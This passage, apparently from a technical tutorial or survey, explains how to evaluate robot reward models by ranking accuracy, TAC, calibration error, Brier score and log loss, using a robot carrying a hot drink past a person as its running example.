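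| Measure | All 100 pairs | 80 success-versus-failure pairs | 20 safe-versus-fast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean score gap | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

The model scores the dangerous execution higher whenever both executions succeed, even though its overall figures would satisfy many readers. Adding more easy pairs would push its accuracy arbitrarily close to 100% without correcting this error.

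These figures are usually less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent, because a model tends to get pairs from the same task right or wrong together. Suppose a model gets 80% of 400 pairs right, with ten pairs from each of 40 tasks. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±4 percentage points. If results within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 pairs give about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the interval is about ±9 points.

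A builder can resample whole tasks to find the interval without estimating the correlation. A program draws 40 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs from each, and recalculates the accuracy. It does this several thousand times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Wan and colleagues note that papers usually report agreement as a single number, without an interval.

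### Ties and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Reward models that score executions from 1 to 5 will often give two successes the same score. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a ranking measure with an explicit rule for ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which is based on a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b:

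$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs whose order under the reward matches the person's ranking, and $Q$ is the number whose order is reversed. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5.

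Suppose a person has a clear preference in each of ten pairs, and the model orders three correctly, orders one wrongly and ties six. TAC is $2/\sqrt{10 \times 4}$, or 0.32. Pairwise accuracy is 75% if ties are left out, 60% if they get half credit and 30% if they count as errors. Two papers could report very different accuracies for the same model by treating ties differently.

TAC can also compare groups of trajectories by their average return, which suits fast trajectories that make harm more likely but not certain. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, which ranks above the parked car. For the cup, the builder could compare a hundred close passes, including any in which someone knocks the cup, with a hundred wide ones.

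Like other ranking measures, TAC can't show whether a model's probabilities are right. A later paper turns it into a training loss, which makes the point more sharply. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues train reward models to maximise the average of

$$y \tanh(\alpha\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the score gap between the two trajectories in a pair, $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and −1 if they chose the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function responds to the gap. If eight in ten people choose the slow pass, the average is $0.6\tanh(\alpha\Delta)$, which keeps rising as the gap grows, whereas the usual pairwise loss settles at a gap of 1.39. The new loss limits the damage that a wrong label can do, and the resulting models matched or beat those trained with the usual loss on three simulated control tasks.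 But the size of the gap no longer reflects how many people agreed, so it shouldn't go into the Bradley-Terry formula.

TAC has helped people design rewards by hand. In a study of 11 practitioners, split into groups of six and five, those who saw TAC while tuning a reward for a simulated lunar lander produced policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for those who did not. Neither of these papers tested robot manipulation.

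### Three reward models against human evaluators

Tian and colleagues did test manipulation, with real robots. Their paper, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, and it begins by measuring how three existing models rank real executions:

- For ReWiND, Tian's group used expert videos from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and altered versions of them.
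- GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video. The frames arrive in random order, and the prompt asks for an independent judgement of each.
- Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. It takes video from three cameras and an image of the goal.

The executions came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies without knowing which policy is which. An evaluator writes a task, runs several policies from similar starting positions and scores each execution from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six executions each.

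For task $c$, let $P_c$ be the set of pairs with different human scores, and let $D_c$ be the share of those pairs that the model's summed rewards order differently from the evaluator. The accuracy is then

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Tasks with more executions count for more, because a task with six executions can contribute 15 pairs and a task with two can contribute only one. If the model gives both executions in a pair the same total, the pair counts as a disagreement.

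The three models had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 0.6s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring, and to 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, which is not far above chance. An overall figure would mostly reflect pick-and-place, which made up 427 of the 723 tasks. Only 47 tasks involved tools, so with one pair per task the 95% interval for tool use would be about ±14 points. More pairs per task would narrow the interval, but not in proportion to the number of pairs, so it isn't clear that all three models beat chance on tool use.

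The decline may partly reflect closer human scores on the harder tasks, not just the tasks' difficulty. A pair counts whether the human scores are 0 and 100 or 80 and 81. If executions of the harder tasks tended to get similar scores, any judge would find their pairs harder to order. Breaking the results down by the difference in human scores would help settle this.

Two videos illustrate the mistakes. In one, filmed on the group's own robot, the lid strikes the bowl, and the rewards from all three models keep rising through the collision. In the other, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Tian and colleagues think the models respond to signs of progress that usually accompany success and give too little weight to the harm that people notice.

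### Why frame order misses the collision

Value-order correlation, a common test of such models, can't reveal these mistakes. It measures the rank correlation between the model's scores and the order of the frames in expert videos. Scores that rise steadily from the first frame to the last get a perfect 1. The expert videos contain few failures, if any, so the test doesn't show how the model scores behaviour when something goes wrong.

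The problem would be worse on unsafe videos, where the same measure can rank a model that detects danger below one that does not. Suppose a five-frame video shows a cup passing too close to someone in the third frame. A model that does not account for the person might score the frames 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, giving a correlation of 1 with frame order. A model that detects the danger might score them 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, giving a correlation of only 0.7.

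### Can examples of failure fix it?

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without retraining it. They tried three versions of the prompt. The first contained only text, a language model's summary of the evaluators' comments on how robots had failed at the task. The second added images from real failures, and the third also added a reward for each time step of a bad execution.

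Nobody had labelled those per-step rewards, so the researchers constructed them. For a pair of executions that an evaluator had compared, they ran GVL ten times and kept a set of rewards whose totals matched the evaluator's ranking. They then used the rewards for the worse execution as the example.

Text alone made little difference. Adding images improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures such as grasping the wrong object are usually obvious. Per-step rewards helped most on the hardest tasks, with a gain of about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper partway through, and GVL's scores fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included the per-step rewards.

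GVL scored too generously with the standard prompt, even though that prompt allowed a reward of 0 for a clear safety violation. Concrete examples improved its scoring. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains are weaker evidence of how GVL would perform on a task for which nobody has collected failures. GVL also scores each frame independently, so it has little basis for judging speed, even with examples.

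The kind of bad behaviour in the examples also matters. Examples of a dropped wiper or a missed grasp teach a model to recognise task failure, which is what the 80 easy pairs in the earlier example tested. For the cup, the model needs examples in which the robot delivers the drink but passes too close.

### Objections to collecting more bad data

Tian and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. They reply that this material rarely shows a robot's mistakes along with a human judgement of how bad they were. Their results support this reply, at least for GPT-5 in 2025.

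Another objection is that more videos won't help because a camera can't show force. Tian's group point out that the human evaluators managed without force readings. That is a good answer for the lid and the nuts, where the harm is visible. It is weaker for harm the evaluators couldn't see, because the models were judged against the evaluators' scores, and missing a hidden knock would never have counted as a mistake. The objection still applies to a robot that might press too hard on someone's arm.

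Some researchers would rather estimate the model's uncertainty than collect dangerous data. Tian and colleagues reply that the false positive rate, here the share of bad executions that the model accepts, is very hard to calibrate from good executions alone. This seems right, since measuring the rate requires some bad executions. But checking an uncertainty estimate might take far fewer bad executions than training a reward model, so their reply is a stronger argument for collecting some bad data than for collecting a lot.

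The last objection is that engineers should write rules instead of learning rewards. The paper responds that rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world, and that rules and learned rewards may work well together. This is convincing for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, but the clearance rule for the cup is short, and engineers need it anyway to label the pairs for the separation test.

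The study provides limited evidence about safe and fast trajectories. The pairs weren't chosen to set speed against safety, and a human score of 60 could reflect a clumsy grasp, an unfinished task or a dangerous movement. The accuracy measures ranking, not probabilities. None of the three is a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on human choices, which might do better or worse on the same executions.

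### Scores that ignore how the robot got there

A reward model can score perfectly on a benchmark and still be unable to rank the two cup passes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models' scores for 2,831 real-robot examples, on a scale of 1 to 5, with labels that people had checked. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691, while the worst model's error was 1.607. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

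However, all five levels of the scoring guide describe the final state. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement, and both cup passes end with the cup on the table. A model that applied this guide without error would therefore give both passes a 5, and every safe-versus-fast pair would tie.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, misjudged even final states. It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel it was supposed to be lying on. In the model's description of the closed-drawer video, the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model inferred the usual sequence of events from partial evidence. If a model does the same with a video of a cup carried past a person, it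 could describe an unsafe delivery as uneventful.

Their experiments also show that the choice of negative examples matters. They created failures from successful videos by changing the written instruction or cutting the video short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 across the whole benchmark, but hardly changed on RoboArena's executions. *DenseReward* (2026) also reports that a model trained on synthetic failures predicts progress with low error. Both results fit the argument of Tian's group that models need bad examples. But a video that is cut short or paired with the wrong instruction is still an example of an unfinished task, so we can't tell from either result whether such training helps a model recognise an unsafe success.

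### Rewording the instruction

Many of these models also take a written instruction as input, and rewording it can change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, took 2,390 trajectories from Lee's benchmark and wrote 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. Some replaced words with synonyms, some changed the sentence structure, and some turned an action into a goal, such as changing "put the cup on the table" to "the cup should be on the table". Three language models checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

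The researchers counted how often the same trajectory received a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases switched between actions and goals, this happened to 61% of trajectories with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 11% with Lee's larger model. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent. Consistent scores can also be inaccurate. When the paraphrases used synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory scores to only 5% of trajectories, but its average error was about one level.

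Jeung's group also measured pairwise accuracy, which ranged from 61% for Llama 4 Scout to 86% for Lee's larger model. Across the 11 models, those with fewer self-contradictions tended to rank pairs more accurately (the correlation between self-contradiction and accuracy was −0.89). But the test included only pairs with different progress scores. The two cup passes would both score 5, so the test would have excluded them.

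A builder can repeat the separation test with several wordings of the instruction and count the pairs in which the winner changes. In Jeung and colleagues' data, seven wordings revealed most of the contradictions found with 15. They discarded paraphrases that added words such as "slowly", because these change the task. For the cup, "carefully" is worth testing separately, to see whether it widens the reward gap between the wide and close passes or only the gap between the slow and fast ones.

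Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced the contradictions but required running the model more often. Training with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently worked better. For paraphrases that switched between actions and goals, it reduced the share of trajectories on which one small model gave contradictory scores from 20% to about 6%.

### Does a better ranking give a better policy?

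In Lee and colleagues' simulated experiments on three manipulation tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out executions tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83). On a real arm, training with their reward model raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards and 10% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. Each success rate comes from 20 trials and doesn't measure safety, so a policy that became faster and more dangerous could have scored just as well.

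*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) ranked 400 test demonstrations for each type of robot and found that closer agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't necessarily lead to better policies. One likely reason is that a policy in training finds movements unlike any in the test set. A reward model might rank all the recorded cup passes correctly and still give a high score to a new movement that swings the cup past a person's face.

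## Measuring calibration on held-out comparisons

A reward model can rank the slow cup pass above the fast one and still be badly wrong about how many people will agree. To find such errors, a builder collects people's answers on pairs the model has never seen, groups the pairs by predicted probability, and compares each group's prediction with what people chose. The order of trajectories in the file, or a large number of easy pairs, can make a poor model look good.

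### Preparing the test set

The builder sets aside some pairs from the training tasks and some whole tasks. Held-out pairs from a familiar kitchen show whether the probabilities are right in places like those in the training data. Held-out tasks test the probabilities in new settings, where a network that has memorised its training labels tends to be overconfident. The results table should list the two results in separate rows, because good calibration in familiar kitchens is only weak evidence of good calibration in an unfamiliar one. The builder should not later use either set to correct the probabilities, because that set would no longer provide an independent check.

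Several people label each held-out pair, and the dataset keeps every vote. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to output preference probabilities, reports that most existing datasets have too few raters per pair for reliable probability estimates. It uses labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. A robot builder who did the same would measure agreement with Gemini, which may not judge the safety of a cup near someone's face as people do.

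*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on rating the severity of cyberbullying, cites a 2022 argument that expected calibration error (ECE) is unsound when people disagree. For example, if 70% of people preferred one option but the held-out data stored only the majority vote, a correct prediction of 0.7 would look underconfident and a prediction of 1 would look perfect. Scoring predictions against the individual votes avoids this.

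Finally, the builder randomises the order of the trajectories within each pair and computes the Bradley-Terry probability with the choice temperature the model will have when deployed.

### Drawing a reliability diagram and computing ECE

Each comparison now has a predicted probability that people choose trajectory $A$, and a record of what they chose. The builder sorts the comparisons into bins by prediction, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and finds the average prediction and the share of votes for $A$ in each bin. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average prediction. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. For an overconfident model, they lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. Each point needs a vote count beside it, because a share based on only eight votes can be far from the true share by chance.

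ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{freq}$ is the observed share and $\text{conf}$ is the average prediction. If 60 of 100 comparisons fall in a bin with an average prediction of 0.7 and an observed share of 0.6, and the two values are equal in every other bin, ECE is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06.

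Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can combine overconfident and underconfident groups, so that their errors cancel. Narrow bins contain few comparisons, so their observed frequencies vary by chance, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. With 100 independent comparisons spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, such a model has an expected ECE of about 0.07. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about 0.02. To check whether a measured ECE is larger than chance would produce, one can simulate answers from the model's probabilities a thousand times and compare the measured ECE with the simulated ones.

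A low ECE doesn't mean that a model is useful, since a model that always predicts 0.5 can get a perfect score. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained language reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. On one dataset, reversing 30% of the labels lowered ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise moved the probabilities towards 0.5 and made the model less overconfident. Comparing the models by ECE alone would therefore favour the one trained on corrupted labels.

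### The order trap

Many preference files list the chosen trajectory in the same position every time. Suppose it always comes second, and an evaluator bins the model's raw probability that people choose the second trajectory. The observed frequency is then 1 in every bin, whatever the model predicts, and expected calibration error (ECE) becomes 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to people's choices.

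Two models can each rank 80% of pairs correctly but differ in calibration. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the option it ranks higher is calibrated, while one that always assigns 0.99 is overconfident.

| | Model that outputs 0.8 | Model that outputs 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 80% | 80% |
| ECE from raw probabilities, with the chosen trajectory always second | 0.32 | 0.21 |
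| ECE from confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0.19 |

In 80 of 100 pairs, the calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the trajectory people chose, and in the other 20 it assigns 0.2. The average is 0.68, which gives an ECE of 0.32. The same calculation gives an ECE of 0.21 for the overconfident model, so that model scores better on the faulty test. Only a model that assigns a probability of 1 to every chosen trajectory can reach an ECE of zero on this test.

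The usual remedy is to compare confidence with accuracy. Confidence is the probability of whichever trajectory the model favours,

$$c = \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

and accuracy is the share of comparisons in which people chose that trajectory. The last row of the table shows the result. Shen and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to enter each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. The diagram then covers the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of only the upper half, and the overall ECE is the same. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also uses flipped pairs.

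With flipped pairs, the number of equal-width bins should be even. If it is odd, the middle bin contains both copies of every pair that falls in it, so its average prediction and its frequency are both exactly 0.5, which hides any calibration error there. The flipped copies add no information, so 500 pairs entered twice still count as 500 when calculating a confidence interval.

Both remedies can hide an error that matters for safety. For example, a model might be tested on 100 comparisons between a safe trajectory and a fast, risky one. In 50 of them, the model gives the safe trajectory a 0.8 probability of being chosen, and people choose it 60% of the time. In the other 50, the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and nobody chooses it. The model's confidence is 0.8 in all 100 comparisons, and people choose the trajectory with the higher predicted probability 30 + 50 = 80 times, so ECE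 is zero. But the model overstates people's preference for safety by 20 percentage points in both groups.

When only one trajectory in a pair meets the written safety requirement, it is better to list that trajectory first every time and plot the predicted probability of choosing it against the share of people who did. The order biases the plot only when it depends on people's choices, and here it depends on the safety requirement, which the dataset builder applied before anyone voted.

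### How 900 easy pairs hide an error on 100 hard ones

A test might have 1,000 comparisons, each with one vote and each from a different scene. In 900 of them, one trajectory is obviously better, perhaps because the robot drops the cup in the other. The model gives the better trajectory a 0.95 probability of being chosen, and people choose it 95% of the time. The other 100 compare a safe trajectory with a fast, risky one. The model gives the safe trajectory a probability of 0.92, but people choose it only 60% of the time.

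With ten bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.9 to 1. The average prediction is 0.947 and the observed frequency is 0.915, so the ECE is 0.032. On the 100 safe-versus-fast pairs, the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency is 0.32, ten times as large, although most readers would call the model well calibrated based on its overall ECE.

Chance can't explain that gap. The 95% interval around the observed 0.60 is

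$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.10$$

which is far below 0.92. If the hundred pairs instead came from ten scenes, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same scene, they would give about as much information as 18 independent pairs. The interval would widen to about ±0.22 and still exclude 0.92.

Narrower bins wouldn't raise the ECE in this example. Separating the pairs predicted at 0.92 from those predicted at 0.95 makes the error visible in the diagram, but the hard pairs are a tenth of the data, so their error of 0.32 adds only 0.032 to the ECE. Bin width matters more when a bin contains errors of opposite sign, because they cancel. If people had agreed with the model on 887 of the easy pairs instead of 855, the frequency in the shared bin would be 0.947, exactly the average prediction, and the ECE would be zero, whereas separate bins would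 give 0.064.

Before looking at the results, the builder therefore has to decide which kinds of pair matter, and then give each kind its own diagram, ECE and interval. For the hot-drink robot, these would include pairs that compare a safe run with a fast one, two safe runs, and a success with a failure.

### Adding the Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if people chose trajectory $A$ and 0 if they didn't:

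$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss is the pairwise loss averaged over the held-out comparisons, without any penalty terms from training.

Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, which are useful baselines. Neither measure needs bins. For a Bradley-Terry model, swapping the two trajectories changes $p$ to $1-p$ and $y$ to $1-y$, which leaves both measures the same, so the order of the trajectories can't improve the model's score.

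Both measures combine calibration with discrimination, which is how well the model tells likely choices from unlikely ones. As a result, a badly calibrated model can beat a calibrated one:

| Probability given to the favourite | How often people agree | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.692 |

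The model that outputs 0.99 has a better Brier score and log loss than the calibrated one because it picks the right trajectory more often. Raising its output to 0.999 barely changes the Brier score but increases log loss by almost half. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can account for most of it. This makes it useful for detecting safety errors the model is nearly certain about, but a single mislabelled pair can also raise it sharply.

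To separate the parts of the Brier score, the builder can group comparisons that have the same prediction. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the comparisons, with prediction $p_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall frequency, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures how much the groups differ from one another, and larger differences lower the score. The final term depends only on the outcomes. In the 1,000-pair test, the three terms are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.078, which gives a Brier score of 0.077. Real predictions seldom repeat, so the builder has to group them into bins, which makes the decomposition approximate.

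Calculating all three measures by type of pair exposes the error that the overall figures hid:

| Measure | All 1,000 | 900 easy pairs | 100 safe-versus-fast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.032 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.342 |
| Log loss | 0.285 | 0.199 | 1.060 |

On the safe-versus-fast pairs, the model has a worse Brier score and log loss than a constant prediction of 0.5, although people choose the option it scores higher more than half the time. A constant prediction of 0.6 would have a Brier score of 0.24 and a log loss of 0.673, so even perfect calibration would improve only slightly on the constant 0.5, because people are divided on these pairs.

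Each calibration measure needs a confidence interval, which can be computed by resampling whole tasks and recalculating the measure on each resample, as for ranking accuracy. Resampling adds noise to the bins and tends to push ECE upwards, so for ECE it also helps to use the simulated answers described earlier.

### Several votes on the same pair

ECE compares averages over many pairs, so it can miss a model's error on individual pairs.

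If $k$ people vote on each pair, the builder can estimate this error directly. The squared difference between the prediction $p$ and the vote share $\hat{q}$ is too large on average, because the share itself varies by chance, but subtracting a correction removes the excess:

$$(p - \hat{q})^2 - \frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{k-1}$$

With ten voters and a true share of 0.7, a perfect prediction has an average squared difference of 0.021. The average correction is also 0.021, so the corrected error averages zero. The estimate for one pair is noisy and can be negative, so the estimates need to be averaged over many pairs. Two voters per pair are enough in principle, but more make the estimate less noisy.

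The votes can also show whether the model's predictions match any individual annotator. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings fits the average rater, who may not resemble any real one. If half the annotators are cautious and choose the slow pass 95% of the time, and the other half are hurried and choose it 45% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 is calibrated for the group but off by 25 points for everyone in it. A robot that serves one household would need a test on that household's answers.

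Some models output a range instead of a single probability. *RewardUQ* measures how far the lower end is above the observed frequency, and how far the upper end is below it. If a model gives a probability of 0.85 to 0.97 that people will choose the safe trajectory, and they choose it 60% of the time, the lower end is too high by 0.25. A model that always gives a range from 0 to 1 has no error by this measure, so the width of the ranges must be reported too.

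### Five methods on simulated robots

Zhou and Biyik's 2026 paper provides one of the few calibration results for reward models in robotics. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a spread of plausible reward models instead of a single best one:

1. A small network trains on eight labelled pairs, and the program records how its weights change. From that record, it finds 200 directions in which to adjust the network's thousands of weights.
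2. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over those 200 adjustments. Each new answer updates the distribution through an extended Kalman filter, a tool that engineers use to track a position from noisy sensor readings.
3. To predict a choice, it draws 100 reward models from the distribution, calculates the Bradley-Terry probability for each, and averages the results.

Averaging the probabilities makes the prediction less confident when the sampled models disagree. With $\beta = 1$, if half the models have a score gap of 4 and half have a gap of 0, their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average to 0.74. Averaging the gaps first would give a gap of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

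The filter may also preserve some mistakes. Zhou and Biyik explain that its updates shrink towards zero as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, so an answer that contradicts a prediction of 0.99 may change the model less than one that contradicts a prediction of 0.7. Ordinary training on the pairwise loss instead makes a larger correction to the score gap after a confident mistake.

They compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty:

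- DeepEnsemble trains five networks from different starting weights.
- Dropout trains one network and randomly switches off parts of it, both in training and when it makes predictions.
- Laplace trains one network and estimates how much its weights could change without spoiling the fit.
- LLMCMC trains one network, then draws many plausible versions of its last layer.

Each method learned from 60 further answers, to questions it either selected itself or received at random. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE, computed with ten bins, and the second-best Brier score, behind the DeepEnsemble that selected its own questions. The two rankings can differ because the Brier score also rewards discrimination.

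The main calibration figure covers a single task, a simulated two-legged walker, with three training runs per method, which is too little data to rank methods with similar results. Reliability diagrams in the appendix pool all twelve simulated tasks, which also include mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen. By visual inspection, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the smallest errors in these diagrams.

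A simulated annotator produced the labels by drawing each answer at random from a Bradley-Terry model of the normalised returns, with $\beta = 7$, so roughly 5–15% of answers favoured the lower return. The reward models assume this same rule, so the experiment tests how well each method recovers probabilities when the rule is true, not whether people follow it.

The appendix also shows that the order trap could have occurred, because the dataset always puts the preferred item second, making every label 1. The diagrams cover only half of the probability range, as they would if they plotted confidence against accuracy. Raw probabilities would also fall below 0.5 whenever a model ranked a pair wrongly. The researchers therefore probably used confidence, but they don't state this in the paper, so anyone relying on the ECE figures should check the published code.

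None of the five methods achieved a good log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) with crowdsourced human labels on the same kinds of task. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which their method isn't designed to handle. That is plausible, but log loss alone can't distinguish divided opinion from wrong probabilities. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect model has a log loss of 0.673. A reliability diagram for the human labels would have helped distinguish the two.

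### What exists for real manipulation

Zhou and Biyik also used recordings from SOAR, a dataset of five robot arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. For three of these tasks, they paired successful executions with failed ones and marked the success as preferred. PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the best log-likelihoods, but the paper gives no ECE for this data. Because every pair contrasts a success with a failure, the test could never compare two successful cup passes. The reward models also received only the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it was open, so their input would not include where a person was sitting.

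We found no study that reports ECE on human-labelled pairs of safe and fast manipulation trajectories, so a builder can't look up how large the error usually is and has to measure it.

The closest result comes from *VLAConf* (2026), which estimates the probability that a robot will complete its task. Its tests include 151 executions on a real arm. Averaged over three tasks, ECE was 0.104, the Brier score was 0.160 and log loss was 0.489. These results show that calibration tests are practical on real robots, but task success doesn't distinguish between the two cup passes.

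A task's success rate also affects its scores. The best Brier score, 0.053, came from putting a cup on a table, where the arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts. Predicting the observed success rate of 0.96 every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.038, and a log loss of 0.168 compared with the method's 0.236. Most of the method's apparent quality on this task comes from the robot's reliability. Putting a toy duck in a cooker had a low ECE of 0.053 but a worse Brier score than the cup task, which can happen when outcomes are harder to predict.

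### Choosing among more than two trajectories

A robot that picks from ten candidate movements may need the probability that people would like one of them best. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case:

$$P(i \text{ is the favourite}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that these probabilities are right. Suppose half of all people prefer the slow cup pass to the medium one and the medium one to the fast one, while the other half have the opposite order. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so a Bradley-Terry model with three equal scores is calibrated on all of them. Yet the formula gives each pass a one-in-three chance of being the favourite, even though the medium pass is nobody's favourite.

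Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for rankings in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. A model can be calibrated on complete orders, on the order within every subset of a given size, or on which items come at the top. They prove that calibration on complete orders implies the other two kinds, but neither of those implies it. Calibration on pairs and calibration on favourites don't imply each other either.

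Their experiments show a similar problem in practice. On datasets of film and political rankings, a method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but its calibration became poor when the researchers converted its pairwise probabilities into a single score per item so that it could rank more than two items.

Language reward models have also been tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each model scores four candidate answers. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be more accurate. Across the benchmark's categories, this relationship was among the strongest for safety questions and weaker for mathematics. This is encouraging, but the benchmark contains only text, and the result doesn't show that an accurate robot reward model will be calibrated when a robot carries a hot drink close to someone.

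Testing complete orders soon becomes impractical, since ten trajectories have more than 3.6 million possible orders and almost none would appear in the data. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with smaller tests, such as comparing pairs or picking a favourite. If a robot chooses among several movements, the builder could show people four candidates at a time, ask for their favourite, and compare the answers with the Plackett-Luce probabilities in another reliability diagram.

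## Correcting the probabilities and checking them again after policy training

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a reward model's probabilities. It divides every score gap by one constant, fitted on held-out choices, without changing the network. This works well if the model is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere, but not if the error is confined to one kind of pair. Any correction can also fail once a policy trains on the reward, because the new policy may behave in ways that the held-out choices didn't cover.

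### One constant for every pair

With $\beta$ at 1, the corrected probability is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $T$ is the constant. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. Dividing the gaps by $T$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $T$, so the builder is really re-estimating how consistently people choose.

Builders usually choose the constant with the lowest log loss or Brier score on one set of pairs, then check it on another set. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which studies language models, fits the constant on 11,026 pairs and evaluates it on 11,535 others with different prompts. The constant can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident, with best values of $T$ from 2.7 to 9.0.

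The constant depends on the annotators as well as the model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives the example of annotators who start to behave as if every difference in return were half as large. If they used to label a pair correctly 90% of the time, they now do so only 75% of the time. A constant fitted on careful annotators would be half as large as it should be for these annotators.

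In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, the model correctly predicts 0.95 for the 900 easy pairs but predicts 0.92 instead of 0.60 for the 100 safe-versus-fast pairs. These last two probabilities correspond to gaps of 2.44 and 0.41, so correcting the safe-versus-fast pairs requires a $T$ of about 6.0. Applying the same $T$ to the easy pairs reduces their gap from 2.94 to 0.49 and their probability from 0.95 to 0.62.

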